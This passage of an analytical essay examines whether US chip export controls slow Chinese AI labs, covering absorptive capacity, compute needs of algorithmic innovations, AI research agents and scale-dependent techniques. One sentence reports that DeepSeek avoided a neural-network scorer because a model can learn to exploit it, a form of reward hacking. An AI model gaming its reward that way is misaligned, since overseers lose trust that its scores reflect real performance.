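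All this concerns the direction of research, not the amount. Engineers who spend a year making a model train on fewer chips can't spend that year on something else, and a lab with few chips runs fewer experiments. In a later paper, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, the same economist concluded that a shortage of workers increases the amount of innovation if new technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and reduces it if the technology makes that worker more valuable. By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips should increase innovation only if better methods make an extra chip less valuable. Amodei and Nadella both expect better methods to make labs want more chips. If they are right, a shortage should reduce innovation.

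A constraint does not normally leave anyone better off. A lab with 8,000 chips can switch off 7,000 of them and do whatever research it would have done with 1,000. If that produced better results, the lab could do it without US export controls.

In some cases, a shortage could help. Managers with plenty of chips may overlook savings that a shortage would have forced them to find. A new method may also be worth more to a country than to the lab that pays for it, because other labs copy it, so forcing every lab to look for savings could help the country. But a country that loses seven eighths of its chips needs methods eight times as efficient as it would otherwise have had, just to get back to where it was.

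### The case that export controls backfired

Commentators on the controls often claim more than the theory supports. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, because engineers with abundant compute are under less pressure to use it efficiently. This assumes that American labs were overlooking large savings. According to Amodei, they constantly look for savings and use them to build better models.

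Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that Chinese labs, with less compute, found more efficient ways to do attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. American labs, according to Burke, "initially" just used more compute.

Brookings also predicted that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both efficient methods and plenty of compute. This is a better argument, because the controls could hurt China now and still help it later. But it holds only if Chinese labs keep an advantage in efficient methods, even though many of those labs publish theirs.

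Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic made the boldest case for this view after visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs. In their newsletter, Exponential View (2026), they described the labs as "suffocated by export controls" and credited them with an "efficiency moat". Huxiu published a Chinese translation of the longer essay as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), roughly "Chinese AI may be repeating Toyota's victory over Detroit".

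Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China has an eighth of America's usable compute, but that its labs get four to seven times as much intelligence out of each unit as the original scaling laws predict. They infer this multiple from how small China's lag in capability is compared with its lag in compute, which means they count everything that helps Chinese models as efficiency, including distillation. American labs have also improved on the original scaling laws, so the multiple does not measure an advantage over American methods. Even if it did, an eighth of the compute used four to seven times as well would amount to between half and seven eighths of America's effective compute.

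Their account of how methods spread within China is more convincing. Competition is fierce, most labs publish their work, and researchers take what they know to new employers. DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the memory that attention needs in May 2024, and within about a year, by their account, it had begun to appear in models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group. ByteDance, which has the most compute, is the main exception to this openness. This supports the claim that shared ideas help followers, but methods could spread this way without a shortage of chips.

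Every lab told the visitors that it lacked compute and therefore ran fewer experiments and built smaller models. Graylin (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, likewise found that Chinese labs had reorganised around the shortage but still wanted more high-end chips. If the controls had helped these labs, they would presumably complain less. Impressions from such visits need some caution, since the hosts have a commercial interest in impressing their guests. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* says the guests on one such trip had an obvious role in the companies' international marketing.

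Supporters of this view draw a comparison with Toyota. Steel was extremely expensive and capital scarce, so Toyota had to waste less of both, as Hicks would have expected. It improved its quality step by step and reached costs that Detroit could not match. But Toyota's advantage lasted because American carmakers took many years to copy a whole way of running factories, whereas a rival lab can build a published AI method into its next model. People also remember Toyota because it succeeded, while many other companies that were short of steel and capital stayed small.

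According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump in 2025 to allow H20 sales by arguing that it was better for America if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. Nvidia profits from such sales, but the market size effect supports Huang's argument, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and so more reason to invest. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market before 2023 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The Chinese companies' main difficulty is manufacturing enough advanced chips, partly because separate controls restrict the machines they need.

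Chan thinks the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and that Chinese labs focus on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Some of that necessity is financial. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

But Chan sees efficiency as a race of its own, not only a way to catch up with the best American models. He treats adoption and the use of AI in robots and other machines as separate races too, and says the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level general AI mattered. A cheap model that anyone can download may attract many users without being the best. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies earn far more directly from their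 models, which helps them pay for more compute. Chinese labs could therefore win the most users and still fall further behind the frontier.

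## The view that a follower's own research capacity decides

Economists who study innovation have long argued that companies get little out of other people's research unless they also do their own. On the two views described so far, by contrast, any lab can use a published method once it has read the paper. If the economists are right, a follower's gain from a published idea may depend more on its staff and experience than on its chips. But if labs need a lot of compute to build up that experience, the economists' view is hard to tell apart from the view that compute decides.

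### Why a company needs research of its own

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Their evidence includes psychological research. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they understood programming concepts better.

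Research therefore does two jobs for a company. It produces new findings, and it enables the company to use findings from elsewhere. In simplified form, Cohen and Levinthal's model is

usable knowledge = own research + a × (rivals' findings that leak out + findings from universities and other outsiders)

Here a is the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. Suppose there are 10 units of outside findings, and a lab with 1 unit of its own research can use half of them. The lab then has 6 units of usable knowledge. If it doubles its own research and a rises to two thirds, it has about 8.7. The extra unit of research adds about 2.7 units, of which 1.7 come from outside findings.

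Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm's own research to matter most when outside knowledge is complex, largely unwritten and not aimed at the firm's needs, and when the field moves fast. AI moves fast, but its researchers publish a lot of working code, often for the same problem that other labs are trying to solve, which should make copying easier than in most industries.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model with data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to apply. Firms spent a larger share of their sales on research in industries where basic science was more relevant. They spent slightly less where applied science, which Cohen and Levinthal assumed to be easier to use, was more relevant. Computer science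 was the exception among the applied fields, and Cohen and Levinthal suggest that its rapid progress made it harder to keep up with. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research when more of it leaked to rivals, although leaks should normally discourage research.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns how much firms spent on research, not how well they used other people's ideas. Cohen and Levinthal also had no direct measure of how hard the knowledge was to learn.

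Cohen and Levinthal also warn of "lockout". A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognises which developments matter and finds each new one harder to learn. A lab that is behind therefore has a reason to keep doing research even if it never expects to lead. It can be what they call a "fast second", ready to respond when a competitor makes a major advance.

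### Know-how that papers leave out

Some of what a research team knows is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company can't simply buy this knowledge by hiring, because new staff need time to learn their employer's systems and routines. Hiring still helps, and American labs can pay more. Epoch AI puts early-career researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power.

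The R1 paper is a good test of how much know-how a publication leaves out, because DeepSeek described its reinforcement learning method and other labs immediately tried to repeat it. The method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then strengthens whatever led to answers scoring above the group's average and weakens whatever led to the rest. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong report that their 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same starting model. The researchers suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. ByteDance has more compute than any other Chinese lab, so a lack of chips probably doesn't explain the difference.

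They then worked out fixes of their own. When the model got a problem right every time, or wrong every time, all its answers scored exactly the average and it learned nothing from them. The team discarded such problems and drew new ones until each batch contained only problems that the model sometimes solved, which raised the score from 42% to 50%. They also loosened the limit on how far a single update could raise a token's probability. With the limit at 20%, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2%, so the model soon stopped trying unusual approaches. Raising the limit to 28% added two points.

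With all the changes, the team beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, less than two months after R1 came out. Compute use probably fell by less than half, because the model also had to generate the answers that the team discarded. The team released its code and data, so the next lab could skip most of this work. Because people in the field publish so much, tacit knowledge may soon become public.

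*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists other things DeepSeek kept back, including its training data and many of its settings. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later explained how the company had prepared some of the data. Annotators rewrote examples of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people then checked the results. A follower that wants to use this method still has to hire annotators.

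Other teams built their own collections of 817 to 1.4 million examples, and some of their models matched the smaller ones that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. But Zhang and colleagues report that these collections typically include reasoning generated by R1. The teams therefore relied on the finished model, and might not have got as far with the published method alone.

In a later article also called *Absorptive Capacity*, Zahra and George (2002) separate a firm's potential capacity from its realised capacity. Jiménez-Barrionuevo, García-Morales and Molina (2011) describe potential capacity as acquiring and understanding outside knowledge, and realised capacity as combining it with what the firm already does and putting it to use. ByteDance's researchers understood GRPO when they scored 30%, but they had to run experiments before they could use it well. A shortage of chips does little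 to stop a lab's staff from understanding a paper, but much more to stop them from finding out why their first attempt failed.

Chips don't make up for missing know-how either. Epoch AI notes that the best models aren't always the ones with the most training compute, which would be surprising if compute alone determined how good a model is. It thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, are probably inefficient for their size.

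### How much compute new methods have taken

The most direct attempt to measure how much compute this kind of research needs is by Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main phase of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. He went back to the paper behind each innovation, added up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained, and recorded the speed of their hardware. Some examples:

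| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among many chips | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek's compressed memory for attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | unknown |
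| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. The tests may still need many chips at once, because a method for dividing work among hundreds of chips is hard to test on eight. Export controls directly limit the number of chips, so the last column matters more than the one before it for this kind of research.

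Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this work.

The compute requirements are rising, though. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Most of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 limit are older. Seven of the eight from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than 30 times GPT-2's training compute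 of roughly 2 × 10²¹.

If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that require non-negligible compute will need 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 47 days to perform that many operations. Lab B, with its 2,000 H800s, could complete around 15 such projects a year if it did nothing else, and China as a whole could complete far more.

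These figures leave out a lot, as Barnett acknowledges. They cover only the experiments that researchers reported, not failed attempts, earlier work that a paper built on, or later tests in larger models. They also exclude post-training and everything that closed labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish. But the reported experiments may have used more compute than necessary, since researchers with fewer chips might have found more efficient ways to reach the same results.

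How large is the unreported part? López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had unusually good data on this, because the French lab Kyutai gave them the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Leaving aside the language model at Moshi's core, the compute went on:

- designing the model and tuning its settings, including ideas that Kyutai later dropped: 71%
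- debugging and failed runs: almost 14%
- safety analyses and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it contributes: 11%
- training the final models: less than 4%

A count based only on Kyutai's published experiments would have included roughly the last two items, or 15% of the total. If the same share applied to Barnett's innovations, the true requirements would be nearly seven times as high, and lab B could complete about two of the 2028 projects a year instead of 15. One speech model is weak evidence for such a correction, but it suggests that a small lab can do some research of this kind, though not much.

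Barnett's evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether a follower can innovate at all than whether it can keep up. A lab with eight times as many chips can try many more ideas, even if the smaller lab's hardware could have run each one that succeeded.

### Why copying should take fewer experiments

A lab looking for a new method has to try ideas that don't work. Suppose one idea in ten succeeds, a small test takes 1 unit of compute, and checking a promising idea in large models takes 5. On average the inventor uses 15 units, on ten small tests and one large check. The follower knows which idea worked and uses 6. Copying therefore saves 60% of the compute in this example. It would save 90% if only small tests were needed, but the follower still has to run the large check. That check is hard to avoid because some techniques show their value only in large models. Transformer's *Where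 have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who considers such experiments essential before a long and costly training run.

Inventors use much more compute on failed experiments than followers do, so Barnett's totals may better reflect the compute needed to repeat an innovation than the compute needed to find it. If so, his conclusion about export controls is better supported for followers that copy than for those that want to overtake the leader.

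Kyutai's logs allow a rare comparison within one lab. Developing the language model at Moshi's core, which followed fairly standard practice, took 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. For the main speech model, which was much more novel, the ratio was around 40. Excluding the final runs, the ratios are 5.5 and about 39, so the more novel model needed about seven times as much experimentation relative to its final run. The two models also differed in other ways, and López-Rauhut and colleagues caution against generalising their figures beyond Moshi.

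Comparisons between labs are harder to interpret. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax don't clearly show that the followers saved on experiments. Copying could still be cheap, because followers also choose to spend money testing their own ideas.

Published failures can save a follower some experiments. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes, DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two approaches that failed early in development. The report also explains that DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers because a model can learn to exploit such a scorer in large-scale training. DeepSeek experimented on a model with 30 billion parameters before moving to one with 660 billion. A follower can start from this knowledge, although most papers include much less about what went wrong.

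Other teams quickly reproduced R1's basic effect. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several attempts, including SimpleRL-Reason from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and TinyZero from the University of California, Berkeley. Both used small models, and TinyZero was designed to be cheap. They are good evidence that a university team can reproduce the effect, but not that it could build a model as good as R1.

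Epoch AI's example from biology is more impressive because the team had less to copy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Academics built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute. The academics' expertise let them reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the paper. Closing the ten-point gap may have required more compute, the missing details or both.

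Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. If the rumour is true, an experienced team can use a hint very quickly, but Anthropic has plenty of both research capacity and compute, so either could explain its speed. DeepSeek is better evidence for the view that research capacity decides, because it had far fewer chips than OpenAI but enough people and experience to work out a method that OpenAI had not published.

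### AI systems that choose the experiments

Research capacity has so far come mostly from people, but it may increasingly come from AI systems. These could let a lab get more from each experiment or make up for a shortage of researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had one H100 and up to 40 hours of computation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard for the models.

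Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the compute needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

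The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, since the models could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Choosing which problems to work on is a different skill that TasteVal doesn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing and below the estimated 77% for other humans.

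The models' strength in TasteVal looks a lot like absorbing other people's ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most of the more efficient ones combined published components in a new way, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either. This kind of help is very useful to a follower whose main task is to fit published methods together and make them work.

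An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost much less than one by a human expert, $282 on average against $9,123, mostly because of salaries. About $180 of the $282 went on running the AI systems, and the other $100 paid for 40 hours on an H100 at $2.50 an hour. A lab that uses these systems saves on experiments and staff but needs more inference. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 reason for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that gain could be chance, and the total cost rose by 53%.

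If lab A and lab B use the same AI system, both get 2.3 times as much from their experiments and the ratio between them stays at eight. Lab B may gain more than that if its researchers are less experienced, because the system replaces know-how the lab would otherwise take years to build. TasteVal also measures how quickly a researcher gets results from one chip when each experiment builds on the last. Lab A's extra chips help less in that kind of work than in running many experiments at once.

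But lab A may have the better system. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a lab whose model is three months older than its rival's gets half as much from each experiment. An eight-fold advantage in chips for experiments would then amount to a sixteen-fold advantage. Lab A can also run more copies of its system and let each one think for longer. Cheap AI researchers should therefore help lab B use what others publish, but lab A should gain more from them in the search for new methods if it keeps its best models to itself.

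## Whether techniques pay more to those with more compute

In the examples so far, a shared technique tripled both labs' effective compute, so lab A's lead over lab B stayed eight-fold. The lead stays the same only if the technique is scale-invariant, meaning it gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. The gain from a scale-dependent technique grows with the compute a lab uses it on. If the important techniques are scale-dependent, a published paper helps the leader more than the follower.

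### How a growing gain widens a lead

Suppose that a new technique used on compute C matches the old method on C × g(C), with

g(C) = k × C^a

The constant k sets the overall size of the gain, and the exponent a sets how fast it grows with compute. Lab A has eight times lab B's compute, so once both adopt the technique, the ratio of their effective compute is

(8C × k × (8C)^a) / (C × k × C^a) = 8^(1 + a)

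The constant cancels out, so only the exponent affects the ratio. If lab B goes from 1 unit of effective compute to 3 in each case, lab A ends up with

- 24 units at a = 0, which keeps the ratio at 8;
- about 30 units at a = 0.1, a ratio of 9.8;
- about 45 units at a = 0.3, a ratio of 14.9.

A technique can also have a negative exponent, meaning it helps most on small budgets. At a = −0.1, the ratio falls to 6.5.

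These ratios are in units of the old method's compute. Whatever the exponent, lab B could still match lab A's current model with eight times its own compute, because both labs now use the same technique. If lab B's compute grew four-fold a year, it would reach that level in 18 months. A larger exponent means lab A's model is further ahead in the meantime.

### Evidence from small models

An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), from the same MIT group as *Meek Models*, examines which inventions were responsible. The group took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same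 loss. The best version of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44.

The gains were smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives 3.55-fold, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part fits badly into a modern design, so swapping in one old part exaggerates the importance of the part it replaces. All the scale-invariant changes together gave a gain of less than tenfold.

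They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see which gains grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, grew steadily. Reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a modern Transformer trained with C. That makes a about 0.39 and turns an eight-fold lead into an 18-fold one. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Comparing those two Transformers gives an a of only 0.045, which turns an eight-fold lead into an 8.8-fold one.

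The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised increasing model size much faster than data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without training any models, that the two rules work about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP and that the newer one gains an advantage as compute increases beyond that.

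They estimate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and scale-invariant changes 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Ten years of Moore's law would give 32-fold, so a developer that stayed at that scale gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

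The 2023 estimate of 3,360 is an extrapolation to a budget about 65,000 times larger than that of the largest Transformer run, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula for training compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall to 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 21,400 from an earlier version of the paper, for a period that ends in 2025. Researchers have also published little on how to tune LSTMs at scale, and better tuning might shrink the Transformer's advantage.

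Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. This is a fair reading of the past, but every lab in the present race has used Transformers for years, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't widen the gap again. The switch did make a lead in chips more valuable. Lab B's reducible loss would be 15% higher than lab A's with LSTMs, and it is 21% higher with Transformers. But the absolute difference in loss is smaller with Transformers, because both models are so much better. If lab B uses 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves give a difference of 0.17 with LSTMs and 0.14 with Transformers.

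A second group looked at more recent techniques. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes, each for 50,000 steps. They expected some techniques to help at any scale and others to help only in large models. They measured these compute-equivalent gains:

| Technique | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
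|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of tokens | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two techniques reduced the smaller model's efficiency but only slightly reduced the larger one's. Sanderson and colleagues see this as a sign that these techniques help only at scale. They conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but can't stop it, since the other techniques work even with little compute.

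These results are weak evidence about large models. The two model sizes differ only about two-fold, and full training takes around 600,000 steps. The supposedly scale-invariant techniques lost about half their combined gain between the two sizes, so they seem to favour small budgets. One of the results is also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

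### The dispute over mixture of experts

Mixture of experts, which uses only some of a network's parameters on each token, matters more to the current race because most leading open models use it. Sanderson and colleagues call it scale-dependent and put its gain at 7 to 11, but both figures come from other people's results. The figure of 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 with those of Meta's Llama 3.1, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues also relied on published comparisons, but settled on a constant gain of 2.

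Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group tested the design more directly in *Towards Greater Leverage*, training over 300 models on budgets of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain over a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, grew as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check, they trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but not how fast it grows with compute.

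Their fitted coefficients imply that a is about 0.1 for this design, so the gain would be about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 at 10²² and 11 or 12 at 10²⁴, if the trend continues that far.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, also found savings that grow with compute, in more than 280 training runs. They explain that an influential 2022 study found the opposite because it trained models of every size on the same amount of data, which makes the advantage of mixture of experts shrink as models get larger. When the data grow along with the model, as they do in practice, the advantage grows.

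The theoretical case is less settled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant k, not the exponent. The studies also disagree partly because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and acknowledge that later ways of increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent. The newer experiments are more relevant to current models, so the gain is more likely to grow with scale than to stay at 2.

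The exponents translate into quite different leads:

| Change, and whose figures | a | An eight-fold lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues | 0 (assumed) | 8 |
| Improvements to the Transformer after 2017, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.045 | 8.8 |
| Mixture of experts, Tian and colleagues | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| LSTM to Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.39 | 18 |

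Even on Tian and colleagues' figures, mixture of experts widens the lead by less than a quarter, and estimates of China's compute vary by more than that. A follower would need to fall behind on several techniques that work better at scale, or on one as important as the Transformer, before this effect mattered as much as the chip shortage itself.

Memory limits the benefit too. A mixture-of-experts model has to store all its experts, including those it isn't using. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to run on a 24-gigabyte graphics card shouldn't use the design, but that 16 experts are still worthwhile at 10²⁴ FLOP on a machine with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. The memory requirement is an obstacle for a university group, but Lab B, with 2,000 chips, can spread its experts over several machines.

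### Evidence from 809 released models

Laboratory experiments on tiny models leave open what happens in products. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

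The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to a single model. Under this equation, an eight-fold lead in compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. If lab B's model scores 40%, lab A's scores 58%, which happens to be the same difference as on Amodei's invented curve.

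Mertens and colleagues then estimated how much of the best models' performance came from compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period and the last.

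Compute's share at the frontier is high mainly because the best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold, far more than methods improved. This doesn't show that methods work better for large developers, and the equation assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If newer techniques favoured large budgets, the coefficient of 0.79 should have risen over time. Mertens and colleagues found no significant rise, but the standard error is 0.19, so they could easily have missed the increase of about 0.08 that an exponent of 0.1 would cause.

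Their separate results for ten major developers and model families do hint that the gain from shared progress depends on scale. The coefficients imply a gain of about 51-fold for the larger half of those developers' 122 models and only 1.7-fold for the smaller half. However, each half has just 61 models, and the compute figures for the large closed models are outside guesses. For all 122 models, the estimated gain is 2.2-fold, which is too imprecise to rule out no progress. The overall estimate of 7.5 therefore depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

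Taken at face value, 7.5-fold progress would bring lab B, with no new chips, almost to where lab A was at the start. The gain below the frontier was larger. The compute used for the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and the fall was close to 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These figures probably overstate what better methods can do alone. Nvidia made the 10^21.4 FLOP model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original, and that figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

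The estimates of each developer's efficiency have similar problems. They put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at 60 times. Two models from the same company can also differ 41-fold after allowing for their release dates, so a company's average is a poor guide to its next model. It is still plausible that a follower can get much of the way to last year's performance with better methods but needs far more compute to match the best models.

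### Reinforcement learning, data and longer reasoning

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence stops in 2023. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, where gains follow a different curve. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten such models, the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

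In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report on more than 400,000 hours of training on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A model's success rate R rose with reinforcement learning compute C according to

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

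Methods differ in their ceilings, and the best method on a small budget can be worse on a large one. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and B is 1. The old method has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling with 1 unit of compute, while the new one has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3 units to get halfway. Lab B, with 1 unit, reaches 35% with the old method and 30% with the new one. Lab A, with 8 units, reaches 47% with the old method and 49% with the new one. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is therefore a half for lab B and 4 for lab A. With more than 9 units, the new method passes 50%, which the old one can't do with any amount of compute. The formula k × C^a can't describe this.

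Khatri and colleagues found differences of this kind. Using more precise numbers in the last step of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that rewards good answers also raised the ceiling, to well above that of ByteDance's DAPO. Most other adjustments only changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Both the precision fix and the new formula came from MiniMax, which has a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, so a follower can find methods that work well at scale.

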